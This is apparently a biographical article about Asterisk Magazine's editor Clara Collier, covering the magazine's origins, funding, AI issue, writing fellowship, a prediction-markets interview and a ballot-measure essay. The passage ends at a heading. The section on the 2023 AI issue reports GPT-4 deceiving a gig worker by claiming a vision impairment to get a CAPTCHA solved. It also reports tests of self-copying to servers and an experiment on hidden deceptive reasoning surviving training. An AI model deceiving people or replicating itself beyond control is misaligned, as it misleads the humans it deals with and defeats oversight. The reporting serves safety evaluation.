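# Clara Collier, founding editor-in-chief of Asterisk Magazine

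## Who is Clara Collier, and how did Asterisk Magazine begin?

Clara Collier is the founding editor-in-chief of *Asterisk*, a quarterly magazine from the San Francisco Bay Area that publishes long articles and interviews on science, technology, economics, politics and culture. Collier announced it in May 2022 and published the first issue that November. People who follow arguments about artificial intelligence may also know Collier for a September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at essentially every mental task.

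The magazine came out of effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community, which share many members. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. They tend to work on or donate to global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic prevention and AI safety. Rationalists study and blog about how to reason and form beliefs better, and their community is centred on the website LessWrong and the Bay Area.

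Very little about Collier before 2022 is public. The one firm fact is that they went to Yale. When a reader of the launch post, *Introducing Asterisk*, worried that the new magazine would clash with an existing *Asterisk Journal*, Collier (2022) replied that the journal was an undergraduate arts magazine at Yale, and that they had gone there but never heard of it until they began looking up names. They did not mention a subject or a year. Their profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, goes back only to May 2022, the month of the launch post. No readily found public source gives their earlier jobs or writing, or explains how they came to edit the magazine.

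Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism, dates its first support for *Asterisk* to January 2022, so somebody had a plan and a budget at least four months before the magazine was publicly announced. It remains unknown whether Collier made that plan or joined one that others had made.

### The announcement

Collier posted the announcement on the EA Forum on 26 May 2022. The team wanted committed effective altruists to find everything in the magazine useful, or at least interesting, but its intended audience was what Collier called the "wider penumbra" of people who care about improving the world and do not routinely read the forum. Two commenters asked how those people would find the magazine. Collier did not answer them, but did answer many other questions in the thread.

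Collier expected most of the articles to cover the usual EA causes, but cared less about the subjects than about showing an "EA-ish" way of thinking. By this they meant finding new ideas, taking them seriously and investigating them rigorously while admitting uncertainty. The post's first example was an article in which a superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, would explain in detail the reasoning behind one forecast. Collier wrote that the magazine was for Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in) and well-constructed sentences, and against "easy answers, lazy metaphors, and the end of life as we know it".

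Twelve sample questions gave would-be contributors a better idea of what this meant in practice. One was whether the typical American cow leads a life worth living. Another was why doctors did not develop oral rehydration therapy, a cheap drink of salts and sugar for people with severe diarrhoea, until the 1960s, even though the mechanism behind it is so simple. A third was what had happened since the repeal of net neutrality in 2018, and why so many people had wrongly predicted that it would end internet freedom. Several of the twelve were about easy things that took a strangely long time or a confident consensus that failed. The question about rehydration therapy became an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which the EA Forum's *Asterisk* tag page lists under March 2023. Another question, about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific findings do not hold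 up when other researchers repeat the work, became a piece in the first issue.

Collier excluded pure philosophy, evangelism for effective altruism, and "meta-EA", meaning articles about the movement's own organisations and the health of its community. The stated reason was that such pieces lack broad appeal. The exclusions are still notable because the magazine began inside the movement and with its funding.

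*Asterisk* had almost no staff at that point. Collier advertised for a managing editor, who would be the first full-time hire, for copy editors and fact-checkers at ten to thirty hours a month, and for a web developer for three or four months. Collier asked writers to send a paragraph describing their idea. When a commenter asked about peer review, Collier answered that *Asterisk* was a popular magazine, not a scientific journal, and that as editor they would choose the pieces, consulting colleagues and experts where appropriate.

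As for the name, Collier liked its associations with risk, with stars and "a bigger, stranger future", and with pedantry. The last of these was the point. Part of the attitude they hoped to illustrate was the urge to look into a claim further than one strictly has to, "We like footnotes", and an asterisk marks a footnote. (The most popular comment in the thread expressed disappointment that the magazine would not be about asteroids. Collier invited a pitch.)

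The one substantive objection came from a commenter, Jasper Geh, and concerned biosecurity. Collier had included a sample question about whether there were plausible candidates for the next pandemic beyond flu, pox and coronaviruses. Geh called this an infohazard, meaning information that can do harm just by spreading, and wrote that most biosecurity researchers in effective altruism would not want the topic widely circulated. The worry is that a well-researched list of overlooked pathogens, written to help people prepare, would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Collier replied that they had been thinking about this a lot and had consulted several people who worked in biosecurity at different organisations. They thought it "quite plausible" that a writer could discuss which natural pandemics to prepare for without giving bad actors ideas, but agreed that the subject needed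 caution. They later edited the reply to make clear that this was their current view.

With that answer, the only disagreement left is whether careful editing can contain the danger, and that depends on the article. The pandemic piece that *Asterisk* did run in its first issue was a conversation with the biologist Kevin Esvelt about how to prevent the next pandemic. The magazine's summary of it was about defences against bioterrorism, not neglected pathogens.

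### The first issue

The first issue appeared online on 21 November 2022. Collier (2022) offered it as a distraction from the argument over FTX in *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk*. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, had gone bankrupt ten days earlier. Print copies took longer because setting up subscriptions with the printer turned out to be complicated.

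The issue had ten articles. Jared Leibowich, a superforecaster, wrote the piece on modelling the spread of monkeypox that Collier had described in May. Stuart Ritchie asked whether the reforms that followed the replication crisis had improved science, and Dietrich Vollrath explained what economists do and don't know about why some countries grow rich. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown talked about abolitionism and the idea of moral progress. Karson Elmgren covered China's semiconductor industry. Xander Balwit contributed an imagined report on the genetically engineered livestock of the future, and Scott Alexander, the best-known blogger of the rationalist community, asked whether wine is fake. Collier's post left out one article, on why the United States built so many nuclear weapons. Alexander says in *"Is Wine Fake?" In Asterisk Magazine* that Fred Kaplan, a Pulitzer-winning writer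 on nuclear strategy, wrote it. Alexander also hosted the launch party, which suggests how close the magazine was to the community it came from.

Asterisk's *Inaugural Issue* included Kelsey Piper's review of *What We Owe The Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism (EA). In Collier's summary, Piper argued that the book cannot quite bear the weight of its own premises, and on the contents page the editors called MacAskill's views "eccentric – even within the movement he founded". So an EA-funded magazine opened with a critical review of the movement's most prominent recent book. This is some evidence of editorial freedom, though perhaps not much, because effective altruists argue with one another constantly and they enjoyed the review. One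 of the first commenters asked for a copy of it on the EA Forum.

Some copies did reach the penumbra. In January 2023, forum reader Erin Braid commented under Collier's original post that they had bought the issue for their parents and parents-in-law, whom they described as curious, loyal to paper newspapers and "not super technical or super online".

### Who paid and who decided

*Asterisk* began under fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity holds a new project's money and handles its administration, so the project doesn't have to set up its own charity. In May 2022 Collier said that the sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which managed the magazine's salaries and benefits, and that *Asterisk* was an independent organisation with full editorial oversight.

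In a later forum comment, Collier named the sponsor as the Effective Ventures Foundation U.S., which was the same sponsor under a new name. Zach Robinson explains in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that an umbrella charity founded in 2011 was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism. It later became Effective Ventures, with one legal entity in Britain and another in the United States, while one of its projects kept the old name. Robinson, who ran the American entity, concedes that this is "extremely confusing", and lists *Asterisk* among a dozen or so projects that Effective Ventures was sponsoring in November 2022.

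Collier used the magazine to illustrate how such sponsorship works. They reported to the sponsor's chief executive, and the sponsor kept the magazine's money in its own bank account and had its staff do the accounting. Yet Collier had full control of the project and was turning it into a separate organisation, which would then receive the funds they had raised. Collier must have made the comment between January 2023, when the American entity hired its first chief executive, and May 2024, when *Asterisk* had its own legal entity to receive grants, most likely in late 2023.

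By then every project was leaving Effective Ventures. The collapse of FTX had exposed how thin the organization's management was, and after about a year of reforms, Robinson writes, its boards decided to make all the projects independent and take on no new ones. Collier seems to have started earlier. The magazine's present publisher is a nonprofit called Obelus, named after the dagger-shaped mark that printers use for a second footnote, after the asterisk. Its first tax return, republished on the website Siviq, covers a period beginning on 1 March 2023 and lists Collier as chief executive and no money. The money came the next year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024), the grant of May 2024 went directly to Obelus, and the separation was essentially complete.

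Open Philanthropy remained the magazine's main funder after the sponsor had gone. It had given $730,000 in January 2022 to "incubate and launch" the magazine and $937,231 in April 2023, both through Effective Ventures. The $1,134,769 that Obelus received in 2024 brought the total to $2.8 million. In its 2024 return, which Siviq also reproduces, Obelus reported revenue of $1.27 million. Contributions made up $1.24 million of this, and sales of printed copies brought in $12,501, about one per cent of revenue. The public version withholds the donors' names, but if Open Philanthropy's full 2024 grant arrived that year, it made up roughly nine-tenths of the contributions.

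On paper, Collier has strong editorial independence. The same return lists a governing board with a single voting member and names Collier as the only director, so neither a funder nor anyone else had a seat from which to overrule her. Obelus also reported that it had made all its material decisions informally and had not consistently kept written records of them, which is perhaps unsurprising for an organisation with two employees. But a funder that supplies most of the budget can influence an editor without ever commenting on an article, because the editor knows who decides on the next grant. Open Philanthropy filed its first two grants under growing the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks, which seems a little at odds with Collier's rule against movement evangelism. The two are compatible if good writing on such risks brings people in without preaching at them,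 and that may well have been the idea.

Asterisk's editors write on its *About* page that the magazine is currently supported by donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. They say they have "full editorial independence" and disclose the relationship in any story that may mention a funder. This disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias in articles about Coefficient Giving. It helps less with articles about causes Coefficient Giving funds, such as the risk from advanced AI, because those articles may never mention the funder.

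Collier and their colleagues evidently saw the difficulty, especially with AI. In 2025 they asked for $70,000 on Manifund, a website where projects appeal to donors, to fund a fellowship for people who wanted to blog about AI. In the application, *Asterisk*'s editors wrote that Open Philanthropy had been and remained the primary funder of their programmes, and that they did not want to be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective". *Asterisk*'s account on the site shows that two donations, of $60,000 and $10,000, covered the request, though the money came from much the same circle as before. The prospective donors who commented on the application were Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, and Austin Chen of Manifund, who called *Asterisk* one of the biggest successes in public communication around effective altruism and the rationalists.

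## What has Collier done as editor-in-chief?

Asterisk's masthead still listed Collier as editor in chief in early December 2026, with Angela Chen as managing editor and Nadia Asparouhova as publisher. The podcaster Patrick McKenzie introduced Collier as "editor and publisher" in October 2025, so they had apparently been doing the publisher's job too until fairly recently. People who want to make a major gift now write to Asparouhova.

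In 2022 Collier said that they would choose the pieces themselves and consult colleagues and experts where appropriate. The fullest account of the rest of the work is a 2025 advertisement on Asterisk's *Careers* page for a managing editor to work "side-by-side" with Collier. The managing editor would find stories and recruit writers, take articles from pitch to publication, supervise the freelance fact-checkers and copy editors, look after a new group of monthly columnists and write the weekly newsletter. At least half the job was editing, which might mean helping an academic who had never written for a popular audience, taking out "~100 em-dashes", or making almost no changes.

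The managing editor does much of the detailed editing, and the articles have no editor credits. Collier is responsible for everything the magazine prints, but an outsider can't tell which articles or sentences Collier worked on.

### The AI issue of 2023

Asterisk's third issue, published in June 2023, was entirely about AI. The print edition lists Collier as editor in chief and Jake Eaton as managing editor, along with four copy editors and two fact-checkers.

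*Why Worry?*, an unsigned editors' note in Asterisk, explains how the plan changed. When the editors began commissioning in January 2023, they thought their main task would be to persuade people outside a small circle to take the risks of AI seriously. By June, Britain's prime minister had called AI an "existential risk", *Time* had put the subject on its cover and, the editors wrote, "Our moms are scared." A backlash had also started, and the editors thought many of the critics' questions were reasonable, including whether people who make a living from AI, or from protecting the world against it, might exaggerate its powers.

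The editors themselves thought the threat was "real and plausible" but not certain. AI systems had grown more capable as developers trained them with more computing power, and the editors saw no reason for this to stop at the human level. If the trend held, they expected AI to match or exceed human abilities within their lifetimes. They added that trends sometimes break, and that no one had yet convinced them of "any particular story of certain doom". The note gives the editors' joint view, so it is weaker evidence of what Collier thought than anything Collier signed alone.

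Several of the articles approached AI through other subjects. Michael Gordin wrote about the scientists, generals and politicians who failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb, and Robert Long wrote about scientists' history of underestimating animal minds. Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. The superforecaster Jonathan Mann predicted that American employment in computing and mathematical occupations would grow by 5.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025. He started from 4 per cent growth in a world without language models, added 1 per cent for extra demand in existing industries and 3.5 per cent for new ones, and subtracted 3 per cent for lost jobs. With the pedantry Collier had promised readers, he notes in a footnote that adding the numbers is a simplification and that multiplying them properly gives 5.45 per cent.

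In his contribution, *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander examined how good past forecasts of AI had been. He began with a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. The experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which is about what one would hope for, since a median date is supposed to be as likely too early as too late. They had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

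Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording but mostly different experts, and this time the forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones were reached earlier than the median forecast, and none were reached on time or late. Some had already been reached before the survey, such as beating champion poker players, which an AI did in 2019 but the experts expected in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

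Alexander suspected that the same kind of expert did so much worse because many of them had been picking a distance from the present that sounded reasonable, rather than forecasting a date. An expert who always takes "hard but not impossible" to mean six years away will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the thing happens in 2023, the first answer will look prescient and the second foolish. The two surveys allow a rough test. Forecasts should stay the same between surveys if experts are predicting dates, and move six years later if they are picking distances. The median shift was three years. The 2016 experts had also been very sensitive to wording. They expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2061, but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2138.

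Two other methods did not impress him much more. On Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, the predicted date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply in 2022 after papers that mostly confirmed what forecasters already suspected. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had built an explicit model, which estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI with as much computing power as a human brain. In 2020 it gave 2052, and two years later Cotra's own median was 2040. (Alexander introduced Open Philanthropy here as a charitable foundation and did not add that it paid for the magazine, though the print masthead did.)

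Alexander still concluded that people should plan for AI that can do anything humans can do to arrive in 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin either way. He thought that writing "WE DON'T KNOW" in large letters instead would let people slip back to whichever date they already preferred. This is a good argument for using weak forecasts, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Both panels' forecasts for mathematics turned out to be much too late. The 2016 experts predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals by 2066, and the 2022 experts predicted 2037, but AI systems were doing it by 2026.

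The issue also had two interviews. The first was with Beth Barnes, whose team at the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. The tests had made news because GPT-4 got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes explained that the team's threshold for danger was whether a model could plausibly copy itself to new servers and cover its own costs, assuming that no human tried to stop it. The testers gave the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server with a copy of itself, watched where it failed, then supplied better tools and tried again. They had no good way of connecting GPT-4 to the internet, so a person browsed the web for it, following its instructions on where to click.

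GPT-4 understood this arrangement better than some of the people Barnes later tried to explain it to, but it was worse at using what it knew. When it was asked to run a phishing scam, its plan was to send the emails before building the fake website they linked to.

Barnes acknowledged that a well-behaved model might just have learned to tell humans what they want to hear. One proposal was to train a model to be deceptive in hidden reasoning, have a lab try to make it good while seeing only its visible reasoning, and then check whether the hidden deception had survived. Barnes also wanted labs to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing one. By July 2024 Barnes was head of research at METR, which tests AI models, according to *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024).

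The second interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, was with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who argued that Western observers overrated Chinese AI. He had found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, and he expected censorship to push them away from public chatbots and towards business software. His larger point was that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it, and that China was much weaker at spreading it. About 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 in the United States. Ding's estimate of the lag dates from 2023, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind and led among models that anyone can download. That doesn't refute his argument about spreading, which concerns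 what businesses do with the models.

Both transcripts identify the interviewer only as "Asterisk", so the questions could have come from Collier, Eaton or both. The interviewer had prepared. With Ding, the interviewer brought up a 2018 report and one of Ding's own best examples, the late nineteenth-century United States, which invented little but was very good at putting European chemistry to industrial use. With Barnes, the interviewer asked for definitions of technical terms and admitted to being "a bit confused", which the editors left in the transcript.

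Alexander announced the issue in *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine* on Astral Codex Ten, where he congratulated "Clara, Jake, and the rest of the Asterisk team" and mentioned that the magazine was not always so focused on AI.

### From effective altruism to the Bay Area

In 2022 Collier announced a magazine of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism". By 2025 its careers page described it as covering AI, science, culture, policy and the methods of social science, but "mostly" as putting the subcultures of America's West Coast in conversation with themselves and everybody else. Effective altruism was now one of three scenes that it might help applicants to know, along with rationalism and Abundance, a movement for building more housing and infrastructure. The editors admitted that they struggled to sum up what they did.

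The magazine's subjects had already begun to change. In January 2025, Collier's *Asterisk Mag 08* (2025) advertised an issue on communities that covered the origins of prison gangs, Beijing slang, "wiki wars" and how to "embrace your inner cult leader". But the magazine kept its older interests. That September, Writing Launch's *Updates & Calls* (2025) carried the magazine's request for pitches on hard science, including clinical trials, gene editing and better ways to fund research. The magazine offered $2,000 for 3,000 to 4,000 words.

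In its 2026 pitch guide, Asterisk asks for long essays for four themed print issues, and the winter 2027 theme is secrets. The magazine had published themed issues before, including the AI issue, but print pitches now have to fit a theme. Shorter and timelier pieces go to a blog called Dagger. The guide gives traffic deaths, Carl Jung and the loudness of chewing as examples of suitable subjects, and doesn't mention effective altruism.

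The editors' expectations of writers have hardly changed. The guide describes the ideal piece as one in which somebody had a very specific question and shows how they worked out the answer, which is close to Collier's 2022 example of a superforecaster explaining a prediction. The magazine now covers a wider range of subjects but still uses the same method, which may be why it could move away from the movement that started it without becoming a different magazine.

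The guide also says that the editors reject pitches containing AI-generated text, but it doesn't say whether writers may use AI for research. The magazine has published AI-generated images. In the 2023 issue about AI, every asterisk and the patterns inside the covers were made with the image generator DALL-E. But editors use pitches to judge whether somebody can think and write, and generated text makes that harder.

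In 2023, Asterisk's copyright notice attributed all views to the magazine's editorial staff, "especially where they contradict each other". It now attributes them to the contributors.

### The AI Blogging Fellowship

In 2025 Collier and their colleagues also tried to develop new writers. In an application for funding on Manifund, they argued that much of the growing body of writing about AI was "shallow or insular or both", while the conversations they heard at AI offices and coworking spaces were much better. They also said that several AI policy organisations had asked them to recommend writers to hire, and that they usually had nobody to suggest. They wanted people who already knew an area such as technical safety, hardware or China well but were not comfortable writing in public.

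They borrowed the structure from a blog-building course run by Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes the study of technological and economic progress. They also interviewed people who had taken or organised the course. Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship* notice offered 15 places from 24 August to 6 October 2025. Fellows would work about ten hours a week for six weeks and write three blog posts each, with weekly workshops and help from the editors and a writing coach. The work was remote, so fellows could keep their jobs.

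The mentors were Scott Alexander, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic, and Dean Ball, whom the notice listed under both his own newsletter and the White House's science and technology office. The editors said they particularly wanted writers who could explain the various AI camps to one another. It was sensible to begin with mentors who were likely to disagree about a lot, such as an AI company researcher and a White House policy adviser.

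The $70,000 budget included $40,000 to pay a contractor for ten weeks to develop and run the programme. The editors had chosen Avital Morris, who had taught writing at graduate level and worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The other $30,000 was for stipends, to make fellows less likely to drop out. The notice later listed a stipend of $1,000 per fellow, so 15 fellows would have received only $15,000. The editors have not publicly explained the difference.

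Neel Nanda offered to fund the whole request. He thought the project lacked funding because no existing funder covered it, rather than because other donors had considered it and turned it down. He had discussed the plans with Collier, who intended to be "fairly involved", and he took the magazine's success as evidence that they had some of the skills needed. Nanda had run demanding online programmes and found Collier's ideas for keeping fellows engaged reasonable. He also knew that several people whose writing he wanted to see more of were keen to take part. His comment is the clearest public evidence of Collier's personal role in the fellowship.

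Austin Chen, who put in $10,000, cared at least as much about gaining writers as about the posts they would write. Manifund had struggled to find people who wrote clearly and understood the projects it funded. Chen also wanted an AI safety magazine as good as *Asterisk*, and invited anyone who could run one to get in touch.

More than 900 people applied for the 15 places in *Asterisk*'s AI fellowship, so about one in sixty could get in. In a post whose opening is preserved on the *Asterisk AI Fellows* page of Reletter's newsletter directory, the editors admit to some embarrassment as a magazine that regularly publishes forecasts, presumably because they had expected far fewer applicants. Roots of Progress' *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026) reports 42 fellows from nearly 400 applicants, or roughly one in ten. Plenty of knowledgeable people seem to have wanted to write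 about AI and needed only an opportunity, although an application that took under twenty minutes must have raised the number who applied.

The first fellows lived in places from Hawaii to Dubai. Their subjects included law, the military, development economics, biosecurity, robotics, space and the testing of AI models. The editors planned to republish their posts on a new AI site, asteriskmag.ai, alongside the fellows' own blogs. It is hard to find a public count of how many fellows finished their three posts or kept writing afterwards, which are the results Nanda and Chen were paying for. The editors called this group their "first" cohort but do not seem to have announced a second. Asterisk's Manifund account shows that the magazine withdrew the $70,000 only in 2026, months after the fellowship ended, so it must have covered the costs with other money until then.

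## What has Collier written and said about forecasting and public policy?

*Asterisk* has covered forecasting since its first issue, but Collier has said little about it under their own name. The main exception is a spring 2026 interview with Dan Schwarz, who had just written an essay for the magazine on whether prediction markets benefit the public.

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the US government shuts down this year, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50 per cent expects the contract to be worth 50 cents on average, so they buy, and the price goes up. A trader who puts the chance at 10 per cent sells, and the price goes down. The price settles where these opinions balance, so people read 30 cents as a 30 per cent chance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, Scott Alexander explains that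 if a price were far from the true probability, somebody could make easy money by correcting it. This only works if enough well-informed people trade.

Supporters can no longer blame the markets' disappointing record on a lack of money. According to Columbia Law School's *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026), the two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, together handled under $5 billion of trades in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026.

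### What Schwarz found

Schwarz had been one of the optimists for years. He built Google's current internal prediction market, was chief technology officer of Metaculus, where nobody bets money, and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. For his 2026 *Asterisk* essay, *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, he collected every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, about 194,000. He excluded categories he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities, which left 13,500 markets. He then used his company's AI tools to sort these by the kind of public value they might have, and found 6,797 that could be useful if they were accurate and somebody paid attention.

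| Possible value | Markets | Money traded | What Schwarz concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks, such as wars | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Useful, mainly because journalists quote the odds |
| Predicting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions dominate; those on tariffs are valuable |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85 per cent is on US interest rates, which others already forecast |
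| Holding leaders to account | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds is speculation about the Epstein files |
| Producing new information, mainly on AI | Some dozens | $25 million | Questions too poor to guide a decision |

Sport made up roughly 90 per cent of trading on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up over 80 per cent on Polymarket.

Schwarz measured accuracy using prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. One of his measures was the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. If a market gives an event a 70 per cent chance, it scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The other measure was calibration, which is whether events priced at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time.

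More trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggested that the busiest short markets may attract badly informed traders, or may consist of a handful of people betting thousands of dollars each, too few for the wisdom of crowds to apply. The useful markets stopped improving in early 2025, while betting on everything else boomed.

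The totals depend heavily on what Schwarz counted as useful. He left out elections because polls already give good odds and few people would act differently if those odds changed slightly. He also left out Kalshi's climate and weather category, although he cites a study in which a prediction market forecast the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season better than other methods. With a broader definition, he would have found more value, though probably not enough to justify platforms whose business is mostly sports betting.

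Schwarz concluded that forecasts are now easier to produce than to get to the people who need them, and that most people will eventually ask a chatbot. He says that he runs an AI forecasting company. The market data don't depend on that, but it is a reason for more caution about his prediction that AI will replace the markets.

### What Collier asked, and what they think

Collier's interview, *Behind the scenes*, is undated but probably from about 7 May. She introduces the essay as *Asterisk*'s latest, and kqr (2026) had shared it on a discussion site by that date in *Looking at the data behind prediction markets*.

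In the interview, Schwarz says he had planned to list "early warning" as a main benefit of prediction markets, because he first learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and changed his plans in time. He credits the editors, and apparently Collier in particular, with noticing that the big betting markets can hardly give early warnings. A question needs many traders before its price is informative, and by then the news is already public. The published essay therefore says that the markets monitor risks but don't detect them.

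Collier asked whether any of the betting sites was better than Metaculus. Schwarz thinks Metaculus is more accurate but can't prove it, because scores depend on how hard the questions are. Mediocre forecasters will get excellent scores on easy questions, and Metaculus specialises in hard scientific questions while the betting sites tend to have easy, gossipy ones. Schwarz found Metaculus "scarily accurate" after allowing for this, but he made the adjustment in his head, and he used to work there. He added that Metaculus is much slower to react to news.

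Collier asked what betting is for if a site without it does this well. They recalled the old promise that "once we have real money then we'll get real accuracy" and called the result "so disappointing", even leaving aside the gambling. They also brought up the financial columnist Matt Levine's argument that big investors stay away because prediction markets lack ordinary financial markets' ways of limiting risk. Schwarz agreed and expected Polymarket to go on without those investors.

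Collier then compared this with the rationalist community, to which they said they belong. The early rationalists worked on techniques for better thinking, but that interest has faded as the community has turned to AI. Collier was "not so sure this is a bad thing". They think that the habits of the people around you, such as criticising bad arguments and understanding probability, matter more than any clever new mechanism. This is Collier's most definite opinion in the interview. The only evidence they offered was experience, but the opinion would explain why somebody with their interests edits a magazine instead of building a forecasting site.

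They were undecided about the casino problem. Part of them, the "Puritan part", disliked the idea of people relating to the news as they would to a gambling app, but another part thought it had to be useful for people to get used to thinking in probabilities. Schwarz was more hopeful. He pointed out that a reader can't make sense of "58%" in a headline without thinking about chance, and thought the change in habits might eventually matter more than the forecasts.

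Near the end, Collier asked what they called a "more cynical" question, whether the benefits justified the gambling and insider trading. Insider trading was a current concern, and CJR's *Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?* (2026) reported that Polymarket users had bet half a billion dollars on when the United States would strike Iran, and that new accounts had made six-figure profits. Schwarz answered that he wasn't sure the markets were worth it now, and that he increasingly thought they weren't for anyone who simply wants better information. Collier did not give their own answer.

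They were also puzzled that AI is good at prediction, since a market pools what many people know and a chatbot doesn't obviously do that. Schwarz replied that training pools information too, because a model learns from an enormous number of reports and forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in the summer of 2026, Alexander judged that the best AI and human forecasters were too close to tell apart, with AI slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. On the trend he described, AI should catch up with the top professionals around the end of 2026.

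Alexander still saw a use for the markets. If two companies' AIs disagree about a president, people can see which one makes money betting, or go by the market price, which no single AI company controls. That is a better answer to Collier's question than Schwarz's, though it assumes someone will fix the markets' other problems first.

### The case against Proposition 36

Collier's longest known policy argument outside *Asterisk* is *The Case Against California Proposition 36*, a guest post about crime on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. It appeared shortly before the state voted in November 2024. Collier had already helped Alexander research his 2022 California ballot guide, according to Scene Wiki's *Clara Collier*, an index of the blog.

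The measure would partly undo a decade of reform. California's prisons, built for 85,000 people, had once held 165,000, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the overcrowding was unconstitutional. The state moved low-level offenders to county supervision. In 2014 voters passed Proposition 47, which reduced simple drug possession and thefts of goods worth less than $950 from felonies to misdemeanours. According to Collier, the two reforms cut the number of people in prison and jail by 55,000.

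Proposition 36 would raise the penalties for various drug and theft crimes again. According to Reason Foundation's voters' guide, *California Proposition 36 would change drug and theft crime penalties*, the measure would also add fentanyl to the drugs that carry extra sentences and create a "treatment-mandated felony". In an article opposing the measure, 48 Hills (2024) wrote that people charged with this felony could have their charges dismissed if they finished treatment and could get up to three years if they didn't.

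Collier argued that the measure would imprison many people without reducing crime, and that voters therefore did not have to choose between less crime and fewer prisoners.

They discussed drugs first. Supporters blamed Proposition 47 for a rise in overdose deaths that began around 2017. Collier replied that fentanyl reached California at that time, that it had done the same damage across the country, and that California ranked only 35th among the states for drug deaths per person. States with tougher possession laws did not seem to have done better, though Collier admitted that sentencing rules vary too much for an easy comparison. They gave more weight to studies of drug use before and after sentencing changes, which also found little effect.

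They did not object in principle to offering treatment instead of prison, but Proposition 36 included no money for new treatment places, and 23 of California's 58 counties had no residential addiction treatment. San Francisco had 690 residential beds for addiction and more than 8,000 homeless people who needed treatment. The measure would probably also cut existing treatment funds, because the state had to spend part of its prison savings on treatment programmes. A defendant might therefore agree to treatment and find no bed, and the measure did not specify what would happen next. This is the strongest part of the post because it holds even for readers who support compulsory treatment.

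Collier's discussion of theft relied on a report by the Public Policy Institute of California. Its researchers compared California with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble California before Proposition 47, so that a later difference would suggest the reform had an effect. They also compared counties within the state. Shoplifting may have risen slightly, but it was back at its 2010 level within a year or so, and the recent wave began only in the summer of 2021. Car break-ins did rise. Collier reported this and criticised their own side for overstating the case, singling out a *Los Angeles Times* editorial that had called Proposition 47 "unrelated" to retail theft.

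The finding about break-ins counts against the claim that there was no trade-off, because if lighter penalties increased one kind of theft, heavier penalties might reduce it. Collier answered that San Francisco had since cut break-ins by 60 per cent without longer sentences, by tracking down the most prolific offenders. That is a good reason to prefer targeted policing, but it doesn't show that sentences have no effect.

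The supporters accepted that police rarely catch shoplifters, but mainly argued that officers would try harder if a conviction led to a serious sentence. Collier called this "cruel, backwards" and, if true, a damning indictment of the police. The argument could still be correct about how officers behave, and Collier's post gives no evidence either way. Collier wanted more police officers, better-targeted policing and pressure on departments to enforce existing law, and admitted that police accountability is hard. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, readers argued over whether shoplifters were in effect being released immediately. One defender took Collier to mean that six months in jail was a more suitable penalty than three years and a felony record.

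Californians approved the measure, according to an update to Staudt's *California may take a big step backwards towards more incarceration* (2024). Staudt, another opponent, had cited a projection that it would increase the state's prison population by 35 per cent in five years.

### Grants and conferences

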